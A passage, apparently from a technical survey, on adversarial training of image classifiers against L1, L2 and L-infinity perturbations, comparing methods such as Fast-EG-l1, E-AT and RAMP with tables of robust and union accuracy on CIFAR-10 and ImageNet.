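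They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network by the standards of the field, for 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. The collapse did not occur. The finished network classified 87.1% of unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 60.3% under L1-AutoAttack at ε = 12. The runner-up among the published models they tested was a larger network that Madaan, Shin and Hwang had trained on several norms:

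| L1 budget at test time | Trained on L1-APGD | Madaan, Shin and Hwang |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered images) | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| 8 | 70.6% | 60.6% |
| 12 | 60.3% | 51.9% |
| 16 | 50.6% | 45.6% |

The figures at ε = 16 come from 100 steps of L1-APGD alone, so the full L1-AutoAttack would probably lower them a little. Models trained only against L2 attacks reached at most 31.0% at ε = 12.

Results from the other attacks suggest that the network's gradients are not masked, which was a concern because the network trained on the same kind of attack that makes up much of the test. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the network with 71.8% accuracy, while the gradient-based attacks lowered it to about 60%. If the gradients were masked, Square Attack should have lowered accuracy more than the gradient-based attacks did.

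This gain is much larger than the one in the 2017 experiment. About half of all test images withstood an L1 change of 16, so the median distance to a successful attack was roughly 16. On Chen and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network, EAD needed an average L1 distortion of only 2.6 to reach the easiest wrong label, about a sixth of that distance. In the 2017 experiment, retraining on both sets of fixed MNIST examples raised the corresponding EAD distance by 25%, from 7.2 to 8.9. The networks and datasets differ, and the first figure is a median while the others are averages, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

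Training on L1-APGD examples seems to change which L1 attacks work best. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE for 100 steps on each model, varying the percentage of input values it changed per step. On a model trained against L2 attacks, raising this from 1% to 10% made SLIDE far weaker, and robust accuracy rose from 35.1% to 67.4%. On the L1-trained model, the same increase made SLIDE slightly stronger, and robust accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.7%. This fits the dual-norm argument. If L1 training brings the largest gradient entries closer in size, an attacker loses little by spreading the change over more values.

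The drawback is computing time. Each batch needs ten gradient computations for the attack in addition to the one that updates the weights.

### Fast-EG-l1

One-step training would take much less computation, but catastrophic overfitting is most common with it. In 2023, Jiang, Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a one-step method for L1 that avoids this overfitting. They attribute the overfitting to coordinate descent, the type of step that SLIDE takes, because it strongly favours sparse perturbations, so the network overfits to those and becomes vulnerable to denser ones. Their account fits Croce and Hein's result with SLIDE at 5%, which a fixed sparsity alone does not explain.

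Their method, Fast-EG-l1, takes its step in the direction that is steepest under L2. "EG" stands for Euclidean geometry. The perturbation is updated as

δ ← Π( δ + √ε · g/‖g‖₂ )

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each batch, the method

1. computes g for every image with a single pass through the network and back
2. scales g to an L2 length of √ε and adds it to the perturbation
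3. projects the result onto an L1 budget, which during training is 2ε
4. updates the network's weights on the perturbed images.

The projection Π is the same shrink-or-reset operation as in SLIDE, so it still keeps the perturbation within an L1 limit. However, the number of changed values now depends on the gradient.

A model with four inputs shows the difference. Suppose that the L1 budget is 0.8, that the coordinate step always moves two inputs, and that the Euclidean step has a length of 0.8:

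| Gradient | Coordinate step | Euclidean step after projection |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) | (0.75, 0.05, 0, 0) |
| (4, 2, 1, 1) | (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) | (0.54, 0.20, 0.03, 0.03) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |

The coordinate step produces the same perturbation for all three gradients, though its choice of two inputs is arbitrary when the gradient's entries are equal. The Euclidean step concentrates the change when one input dominates and spreads it out when the inputs matter equally. Training on Euclidean steps should therefore expose a network to a wider range of perturbation shapes.

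The step length of √ε makes sense for images because no value can change by more than 1. This limits the L2 norm of any perturbation within an L1 budget of ε to √ε. With ε = 12, the limit is about 3.46, which a perturbation reaches by moving twelve values across their full range.

How much of the step survives the projection depends on the effective support of the gradient, s. Starting from the unaltered image, the L1 size of the step is

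√ε · ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ = √(ε · s)

The step's L1 size exceeds the training budget of 2ε only if s is greater than 4ε, which is 48 for ε = 12. If the gradient is more concentrated, so that s is below 48, the projection changes nothing. If s is 1,200, the step has an L1 size of 120, five times the training budget of 24, and the projection removes most of it.

### What the one-step method costs and achieves

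Jiang and colleagues compared Fast-EG-l1 with L1 training on APGD examples and with several fast methods developed for other norms. FGSM-RS takes one step from a random starting point, and N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the step. ATTA reuses each image's perturbation from the previous pass through the data. NuAT penalises the network when its outputs for the original and the attacked images differ. The table shows robust accuracy under L1-AutoAttack and training time in hours. ImageNet-100 is a hundred-class subset of ImageNet.

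| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | Hours | CIFAR-100, ε = 6 | ImageNet-100, ε = 72 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 55.8% | 2.58 | 42.2% | – | – |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.3% | 0.67 | 38.0% | 46.7% | 22.1 |
| NuAT | 48.4% | 1.01 | 36.5% | 45.8% | 29.2 |
| ATTA | 46.6% | 0.67 | 33.7% | – | – |
| N-FGSM | 44.2% | 0.65 | 35.8% | 30.3% | 23.5 |
| FGSM-RS | 36.3% | 0.76 | 33.2% | 36.6% | 22.1 |

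On CIFAR-10, Fast-EG-l1 took about a quarter as long as APGD training, and its robust accuracy was 5.5 points lower. It was the best of the fast methods on all three datasets, but it beat NuAT by only 1 to 2 points. NuAT took about 50% longer on CIFAR-10 and a third longer on ImageNet-100.

The 5.5-point gap may understate how much accuracy a user loses with Fast-EG-l1. Croce and Hein's own network, trained with L1-APGD, reached 60.3% robust accuracy, 4.5 points more than the APGD network in this comparison. Different training settings may explain that difference. Their network also classified 87.1% of unaltered images correctly, against 76.1% for Fast-EG-l1, a larger gap than the one in robust accuracy.

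The enlarged training budget turned out to be essential. Jiang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 and tested every network at ε = 12:

| L1 budget in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69.7% | 38.2% |
| 18 | 78.4% | 48.9% |
| 24 | 76.1% | 50.3% |
| 30 | 72.8% | 49.6% |
| 36 | 70.1% | 48.1% |

From 18 upwards, larger budgets lower accuracy on unaltered images, as usual. The network in the first row had the smallest budget and should have lost the least accuracy, but it did worst on both measures, which suggests that something went wrong in its training even if it did not collapse completely. A larger budget probably helps because a single step rarely finds the most damaging perturbation, so one step with a budget of 24 may come closer to the worst case at 12 than one step with a budget of 12 does. Above 18, the exact budget has little effect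 on robust accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that L1 training is inherently more prone to catastrophic overfitting than L2 or L-infinity training. That may be true of the methods they examined, but their own results show that the overfitting depends heavily on the type of step.

Researchers have since found a similar remedy for L-infinity training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) prevent the collapse of one-step training only by choosing the norm used for the attack step. They found that, with small perturbations, the collapse happens mostly under L-infinity and much less under L2, so their method adjusts the norm during training according to how concentrated the gradient is. Their results are for L-infinity and L2 and do not directly cover L1.

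Both failures involve steps that discard the relative sizes of the gradient entries they use. The L-infinity step moves every value by the same amount, and SLIDE's step does the same for the values it selects. An L2 step keeps the relative sizes, and in both settings moving towards L2 made one-step training more stable.

### Loss smoothing for attacks on a few pixels

More recent work has applied one-step training to attacks limited by the number of pixels they change (L0). Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* that most remedies developed for other norms fail in this setting. The results don't carry over directly to L1 training, but they help explain why sparse attacks make training unstable.

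Zhong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against Sparse-PGD and tested them with a set of strong attacks that could change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. They used both the ordinary training loss and a trade-off loss, which adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the unaltered and attacked images.

| Training loss | Robust accuracy, one-step attack in training | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack in training |
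|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 36.2% |
| Trade-off | 31.0% | 61.7% |

The network with the 0.0% result classified 77.5% of unaltered images correctly, but 90.4% of those that the one-step attack had altered. The attack made images easier for the network to classify, perhaps because it computes each perturbation from the correct label and so leaves a trace of that label in the image.

In L-infinity training, catastrophic overfitting is usually linked to perturbation size, because a one-step attack uses the full budget and misses adversarial examples closer to the original image. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this was also the problem here by scaling the one-step perturbations down to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their size. For the network trained with a budget of 20 pixels, accuracy never fell below 69.1%, so the adversarial examples that the attack missed were not scaled-down versions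 of its own perturbations.

The problem was that the one-step attack chose almost completely different pixels from the strong attacks. A larger training budget increased the overlap but did not prevent the collapse. Even with 120 pixels in training, robust accuracy was zero and accuracy on unaltered images dropped to 32.5%. In L1 training, by contrast, doubling the budget worked well for Fast-EG-l1.

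Zhong and colleagues trace the instability to the shape of the training loss. As the weights change slightly, the worst perturbation for an image may jump to a different set of pixels, and the gradient that guides the training jumps with it. They prove a bound on the size of this jump. For two settings of the weights θ₁ and θ₂, with worst perturbations δ₁ and δ₂, the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights differ by at most

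A · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + C · ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4D

where A, C and D are constants that describe how smoothly the network's outputs depend on its weights and inputs. The first term vanishes as the two settings approach each other, but the other two need not. The further apart the two worst perturbations can lie, the larger a jump the bound allows.

For CIFAR-10, Zhong and colleagues compare budgets of 360 changed values in L0, 24 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity. Under these budgets, the greatest possible L2 distance between two perturbations is about 26.8 for L0, 6.9 for L1, 3.5 for L-infinity and 1.0 for L2. The distance is by far the largest for L0, which agrees with the rougher loss that they measured in trained networks. L1 comes next, which may be part of the reason L1 training is more delicate than L2 or L-infinity training. These distances are upper bounds, so they allow large jumps between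 perturbations but do not prove that such jumps happen.

They address this by smoothing the loss with a trade-off loss and soft labels. The first term of the trade-off loss doesn't depend on the perturbation. Soft labels replace the usual target, which gives the correct class a probability of 1, with a mixture that draws on the network's own earlier predictions, so a sudden change in the output for one class affects the loss less.

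One-step training no longer collapsed once the loss was smoothed. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, an earlier version of the paper, Zhong and colleagues report that it reached 63.0% robust accuracy in 50 minutes. Multi-step training reached 65.5% but took more than five hours.

Of the eight existing remedies tried under the L0 limit, five left robust accuracy at 0.1% or less, and two reached 8.9% and 14.1%. Only NuAT, at 51.9%, came close to multi-step training. NuAT also penalises differences between the outputs for original and attacked images, and it was the best of the older fast methods in Jiang and colleagues' L1 comparison. Smoothing may therefore help L1 training too. Because it changes the loss and not the attack, it could be combined with Fast-EG-l1.

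## Training against L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together

An attacker who can't fool an L1-trained network with a few large changes may succeed by spreading small changes over the whole image. Researchers therefore also measure union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under all of several attacks, usually one each in L1, L2 and L-infinity. It can't be higher than the model's lowest robust accuracy among those norms.

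### What training in one norm leaves exposed

Croce and Hein (2021) used L1-AutoAttack to test CIFAR-10 models at an L1 budget of 12. A model trained on L-infinity examples had a robust accuracy of 4.9%, and one that the same developers had trained on L2 examples reached 26.9%. The three models trained against several norms reached between 46.5% and 51.9%, but they correctly classified only 82.0% to 84.6% of unaltered images, compared with 88.7% for the L-infinity-trained model and 91.5% for the L2-trained one.

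These models also differ in size and design. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, made a fairer comparison by training the same small network, a ResNet-18, separately in each norm. They used the customary CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1:

| Trained on | Unaltered images | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
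|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity examples | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 examples | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 examples | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

L-infinity training gives almost no protection against L1 attacks, and L1 training gives little against L-infinity attacks. L1 training protects well against L2 attacks, but L2 training protects poorly against L1 attacks.

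The size of these gaps depends on the budgets. When Tramèr and Boneh attacked a larger L1-trained network with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, half the usual one, it still classified 53.4% of images correctly.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, extended the comparison to photographs and to changes that no norm describes well. They trained 48 networks on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet and attacked each in eight ways. Three attacks used L1, L2 and L-infinity changes, and the other five warped the image, altered its JPEG encoding, or added fog, snow or a striped texture.

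To make the attacks comparable, they scored each network from its accuracy at six strengths of an attack:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's six accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies that training on this attack achieves)

A score of 100 means the network does as well against an attack as networks trained on that attack. An undefended network averaged 14.0 over the six attacks other than L2 and L-infinity.

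Stronger L-infinity training helped against L-infinity attacks but eventually lowered scores against other attacks. When Kang and colleagues raised the training budget from 4 to 32 intensity levels, the L-infinity score rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the L2 score fell from 73.6 to 41.9 and the average over the six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. L2 training did better on those six, averaging up to 50.7.

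They also trained networks on L1 and L-infinity examples together, using whichever example had the higher loss for each image. The table gives the L1 budgets on the 0-to-1 pixel scale and the L-infinity budgets in intensity levels:

| Budgets (L1, L-infinity) | L-infinity score, L-infinity training only | L-infinity score, L1 training only | L-infinity score, both | L1 score, L1 training only | L1 score, both |
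|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 2 | 59.8 | 50 | 48 | 70 | 66 |
| 600, 4 | 72.1 | 54 | 51 | 81 | 72 |
| 1,200, 8 | 82.6 | 59 | 44 | 87 | 62 |

Joint training did worse against both L1 and L-infinity attacks than training on L1 alone. Something probably went wrong in the joint training itself, because adding L-infinity examples should have improved the L-infinity score even if the norms conflict. The L1 budgets were also larger than the 255 that Croce and Hein later used on ImageNet, and the L1 attack was a Frank–Wolfe method, a type that Tramèr and Boneh found weaker than SLIDE.

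### Why L1 and L-infinity robustness can conflict

Even with perfect training, a single model may not be able to resist both kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for a simple artificial dataset with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d + 1 features:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x_d each follow a normal distribution with mean y·η and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

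The first feature is a strong clue to the label. Each of the others is a very weak clue, but together they can be just as informative. Suppose that p₀ is 95%, d is 10,000 and α is 2, so that η is 0.02.

A classifier that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time. An L-infinity attacker who can move each feature by 0.04 can't change the sign of x₀, but an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x₀ from 1 to −1.

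A classifier that adds up the other 10,000 features is right about 98% of the time. For the label +1, their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so an L1 change of 2 makes almost no difference. But the L-infinity attacker can lower every feature by 0.04, which moves the average to −200 and makes the classifier wrong about 98% of the time.

The theorem states that, for any classifier, the error rates under an L-infinity attack with budget 2η and an L1 attack with budget 2 average at least one half. A classifier that always answers "+1" achieves an average of one half.

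This follows because the two attackers can make inputs from opposite classes look identical. When the label is +1, the L-infinity attacker leaves x₀ alone and lowers all the other features by 2η. When the label is −1, the L1 attacker flips x₀ and leaves the other features alone. In both cases, x₀ is then +1 with probability p₀ and the other features have a mean of −η. The two sets of attacked inputs have the same distribution but different labels, so raising a classifier's accuracy on one set lowers its accuracy on the other by the same amount. The same argument works with the labels swapped, so the two error rates add up to at least 100%.

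The result depends on budgets that exactly match the data. Tramèr and Boneh also found settings of the same data model in which a nonlinear classifier can resist both attacks. They caution that such distributions are much simpler than real images.

On CIFAR-10 the conflict was much milder. Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity and about 7.8 in L1. A model trained only on L-infinity examples had a robust accuracy of 71.0% against L-infinity attacks, and one trained only on L1 examples had 66.2% against L1 attacks. If the two goals did not conflict, a single model could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%, but their best model reached 61.1%. That model had 100% accuracy on the training images, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the model may have memorised more because it couldn't find features that resist both attacks.

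Results were worse on MNIST, where networks trained on all three norms had a union accuracy of only about 50%, although separate networks trained on one norm each did well against that norm. The jointly trained networks had learned the same gradient-masking threshold filters as the L-infinity-trained MNIST model, so they reached a low training loss without becoming robust to L1 or L2 changes.

### Average, worst case and MSD

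Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train on several norms. Both run a separate attack in each norm on every image. The average method, AVG, trains on all the resulting examples:

loss = average over p of [ the maximum over δ in Sₚ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here Sₚ is the set of perturbations within the budget for the norm p. The worst-case method, MAX, replaces the average over p with the maximum, so it trains only on the most damaging example for each image and directly targets union accuracy. AVG trains on every example it computes, including those the network already classifies correctly.

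Maini, Wong and Kolter combined the norms in a single attack, MSD. At each step, MSD computes the gradient once and tries three moves from the current image: a change of equal size to every value for L-infinity, a change in proportion to the gradient for L2, and a change to the values with the largest gradient entries for L1. It keeps the move that raises the loss most and repeats from there. The attack can therefore switch norms from one step to the next, which MAX can't do.

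Madaan, Shin and Hwang tried a faster method that picks one norm at random for each batch. All of these methods use L2 attacks during training, but Croce and Hein argued that L2 attacks are unnecessary at the usual perturbation sizes.

### Training on the two extreme norms

Their method, extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), uses only L1 and L-infinity attacks, one of the two for each batch. Some changes within the L2 budget of 0.5 exceed both the L1 and L-infinity budgets, so training this way might seem to leave the model open to L2 attacks. For example, an attacker can move one value by slightly more than 8/255 and spread the rest of a total change of just over 12 evenly across the other 3,071 values. This perturbation has an L2 size of only about 0.22.

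A linear model that resists every perturbation within the two budgets also resists many outside them. If neither of two perturbations changes a linear model's label, no weighted average of them does. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the two budgets, and it contains every perturbation with an L2 size up to about 0.61, which covers the whole L2 budget.

The dual-norm rule gives this figure. The weights w of a linear model can be scaled so that an attacker has to lower the score by 1. If the model then resists all L1 changes up to 12, no weight can be larger than 1/12. If it also resists all L-infinity changes up to 8/255, the absolute weights can add up to at most 255/8, or 31.875. L2 attacks are easiest when ‖w‖₂ is as large as these limits allow. The largest possible value is about 1.63, with 382 weights of 1/12 and one of half that size. The attacker then needs an L2 change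 of 1/‖w‖₂, or about 0.614. Croce and Hein print 0.6178, but their formula also gives 0.614.

Neural networks are not linear, so Croce and Hein tested whether the argument still holds for them. They trained networks with several pairs of budgets, ranging from 16/255 in L-infinity with 6 in L1 to 4/255 in L-infinity with 24 in L1. The largest L2 ball that fits inside the convex hull has about the same radius for every pair, while the largest that fits inside the union of the two budgets has a radius between 0.13 and 0.44, depending on the pair. All the networks had similar L2 robustness, as expected from the hull argument. An earlier result also fits. When Tramèr and Boneh attacked their best CIFAR-10 model with mixtures of L1 and L-infinity changes, its accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

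Croce and Hein compared E-AT with the other methods by training the ResNet-18 from scratch. The last column gives the time for one pass through the training data, measured when they fine-tuned the same network. L-infinity training alone took 151 seconds per pass.

| Method | Unaltered images | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random norm | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
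| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |

E-AT never trained on an L2 example, yet it was slightly more robust in L2 than MAX and MSD. Its union accuracy was 1.6 points below that of MAX, but each pass took about a third as long.

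In every row, union accuracy is within two points of L-infinity accuracy, so a model that classifies an image correctly under the L-infinity attack nearly always does so under the L1 and L2 attacks too. At these budgets, raising union accuracy requires better L-infinity robustness, and a few more points of L1 robustness would barely raise it.

E-AT can also extend an existing robust model to the other norms. In this case it chooses the L1 attack for a batch with probability

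e₁ / (e₁ + e∞)

where e₁ and e∞ are the model's recent error rates under the two attacks. If the model misclassifies 90% of L1 examples and 50% of L-infinity examples, about 64% of batches use L1.

Croce and Hein used this method to fine-tune a WideResNet-70-16, a very large L-infinity-trained network, for only three passes with 500,000 extra images. Its L1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3% and its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%. On ImageNet, one pass raised the union accuracy of a small vision transformer from 2.7% to 26.7%, with budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 255 in L1.

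### RAMP

Fine-tuning in a new norm can quickly undo earlier robustness. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) found that an L-infinity-trained network lost much of its L-infinity robustness after one pass of training on L1 examples. E-AT also caused a large loss, even though it keeps using L-infinity examples.

Their method, RAMP, computes an L1 and an L-infinity example for each image and minimises

loss = L_max + λ · KL(p∞ ‖ p₁)

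L_max is the ordinary training loss on the more damaging of the two examples, as in MAX. The second term, weighted by the constant λ, compares the network's probabilities for the L-infinity example, p∞, with those for the L1 example, p₁. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

RAMP applies the second term, a penalty, only to images whose L-infinity example the network still classifies correctly. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 70% on the L-infinity example of a cat and 30% on the L1 example, the penalty pushes the L1 prediction towards the L-infinity one. If the network had misclassified the L-infinity example, the penalty would push the L1 prediction towards the same mistake.

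The second part of RAMP is meant to preserve accuracy on unaltered images. In each pass, Jiang and Singh train one copy of the network on unaltered images and another on adversarial ones. They then compare the two weight updates layer by layer and add the useful part of the first to the second.

Jiang and Singh pair L1 with L-infinity because, by their account, these two budgets contain the largest volumes of perturbations. But by the standard volume formulas, an L1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10 has the smallest volume of the three, smaller than that of an L2 budget of 0.5. Croce and Hein's convex-hull argument is a better reason for choosing the same pair.

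A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with RAMP at the usual budgets reached a union accuracy of 44.6% and classified 81.2% of unaltered images correctly. MAX reached 44.0% and 80.4% in Croce and Hein's tests, so RAMP's advantage is small and could partly come from differences in training. Fine-tuning with RAMP gave union accuracies of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet.

Fine-tuning can also undo robustness to changes that norms don't describe. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on new attacks as they appeared, including spatial distortions and recolouring. They proved that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far the attacks can move its logits, apart from a sampling error. Penalising these movements raised union accuracy over L2 changes, spatial distortions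 and recolouring by about 5.5 points.

### Union accuracy in 2026

Two studies from 2026 report union accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they use different budgets. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the customary budgets and examines whether the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, matters. Adversarial training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Muon, a recent optimiser, makes each layer's update approximately orthogonal, so that no single direction dominates.

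Yan and colleagues trained five networks on L1 and L-infinity examples, choosing one norm at random for each batch. For each network, they selected the version with the best L-infinity robustness during training:

| Network | Unaltered images, SGD | Union, SGD | Unaltered images, Muon | Union, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.2% | 40.4% | 77.5% | 39.3% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 78.2% | 37.7% | 73.3% | 37.9% |
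| WideResNet-34-20 | 75.4% | 36.5% | 76.4% | 39.2% |
| Vision transformer, base | 66.4% | 29.6% | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Vision transformer, large | 69.9% | 32.5% | 63.9% | 28.2% |

Muon clearly helped on only one of the five networks. A third optimiser, SAM, which favours weights where small changes raise the loss only slightly, gave the study's best union accuracy. On the WideResNet-34-10, its union accuracy was 40.6% and its accuracy on unaltered images was 78.8%.

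Larger networks did not do better here, and all these results are below the 44.6% that Jiang and Singh reported for a ResNet-18 in 2024. This doesn't mean that methods have got worse, because Yan and colleagues wanted to compare optimisers, and their training method resembles the ones in Croce and Hein's comparison that need less compute.

In one of their runs with Muon, the WideResNet-34-20's L1 accuracy fell suddenly from 47.7% to 11.1% late in training. Its L-infinity accuracy fell only from 40.0% to 37.9%, and its accuracy on unaltered images rose to 86.5%, so anyone monitoring only those two figures would have missed the failure.

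Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, added a penalty to RAMP that reduces correlations among a network's weights. They trained a ResNet-18 and tested it with AutoAttack at two other sets of budgets, both with an L1 budget of 12:

| L-infinity and L2 budgets | Method | Unaltered images | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 and 0.5 | E-AT | 87.2% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
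| 2/255 and 0.5 | RAMP | 86.3% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 2/255 and 0.5 | RAMP with S2O | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | E-AT | 83.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | RAMP | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | RAMP with S2O | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

The 59.9% union accuracy is much higher than the others for a ResNet-18, mainly because the L-infinity budget is a quarter of the usual one. This makes L1 the hardest norm to defend against, so better L1 robustness directly raises union accuracy.

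S2O itself added 0.8 and 0.4 points. When Croce and Hein repeated their ResNet-18 fine-tuning five times per method, union accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.8 points, so S2O's gains could be partly due to chance.

The lower half of the table also shows a case where the convex-hull argument fails. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L1 budget of 12, the hull covers L2 changes only up to about 0.61, far less than the L2 budget of 1.5. E-AT's L2 accuracy was only 25.5%, about 12 points below RAMP's.

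### The cost of adding L1 examples

Since E-AT uses only L1 and L-infinity examples, comparing it with L-infinity training alone shows the effect of adding L1 examples. On Croce and Hein's ResNet-18, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.0% to 81.9% and L-infinity accuracy from 48.1% to 43.0%. L1 accuracy rose from 6.3% to 53.0% and L2 accuracy from 59.7% to 66.4%.

The SGD results from Yan and colleagues allow the same comparison on five networks. Each cell gives the figure for L-infinity training alone, followed by the figure for training on both norms:

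| Network | Unaltered images | L-infinity | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.6% → 79.2% | 45.8% → 40.8% | 8.1% → 52.2% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 80.0% → 78.2% | 44.1% → 38.2% | 8.0% → 50.5% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 76.0% → 75.4% | 41.1% → 36.8% | 8.3% → 48.2% |
| Vision transformer, base | 64.7% → 66.4% | 31.0% → 29.6% | 32.6% → 44.8% |
| Vision transformer, large | 70.2% → 69.9% | 34.3% → 32.5% | 35.0% → 47.4% |

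The three convolutional networks lost 4 to 6 points of L-infinity accuracy and gained about 40 to 44 points of L1 accuracy. Their accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 2 points.

The vision transformers lost and gained less accuracy, because L-infinity training had already given them about one-third accuracy against L1 changes. The severe weakness of L-infinity-trained models to L1 changes may therefore be partly specific to convolutional networks. However, these transformers were also much less accurate overall, and two models are too few to confirm this.

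With Muon, most of the apparently much larger drop in accuracy on unaltered images comes from which versions of the model were selected. On the WideResNet-34-10, adding L1 examples lowered this accuracy from 83.2% to 73.3% in the selected versions, but those came from different points in training. At the end of training, the figures were 86.0% and 85.2%.

Accuracy can fall further when the starting model is very robust. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned a WideResNet-70-16, its L-infinity accuracy fell 11.3 points, from 65.6% to 54.3%. Their small ImageNet transformer lost 5.3 points of L-infinity accuracy and 4.8 points of accuracy on unaltered images.

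### Whether L1 examples complement the others

The 2017 EAD paper claimed that L1 examples complement adversarial training, and tested them together with L2 examples on MNIST. Later CIFAR-10 results support adding L1 examples to L2 training, but not the reverse. An L2-trained ResNet-18 has an L1 accuracy of only 25.3%, so L1 examples can add a lot. An L1-trained one already has an L2 accuracy of 64.9%, less than 4 points below the L2-trained network, so L2 examples add little. Similarly, in the 2017 experiment, training on both kinds did hardly better than training on EAD examples alone.

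L1 training may prepare a network well for L2 training. Croce and Hein fine-tuned an L1-trained ResNet-18 on L2 adversarial examples for three passes, and it became more robust to L2 changes than the network they had trained on L2 examples from scratch.

Whether adding L1 examples to L-infinity training helps depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who can use either kind of change will fool a convolutional network trained only on L-infinity examples more than 90% of the time. Training on L1 examples as well lowers this to about 60%. But if the attacker can make only L-infinity changes, adding L1 examples makes the network less robust.

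L1 examples also seem to help against attacks not used in training. Croce and Hein tested larger networks, WideResNet-28-10s, against eight such attacks, including patches, frames, fog and snow. The L-infinity-trained network classified 2.0% of images correctly under all eight, the L2-trained network 4.5%, the L1-trained network 8.6% and the E-AT network 15.9%. These accuracies are low, but E-AT's is almost twice that of the best network trained in a single norm. Kang and colleagues had found no such benefit from joint training, although they tried L1 and L-infinity together only with large L1 budgets and a weaker attack.

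The methods that produced these gains all recompute their adversarial examples for every batch, unlike the 2017 method, which added a fixed set of EAD examples to the training data. The most successful ones use L1 attacks developed after 2017.
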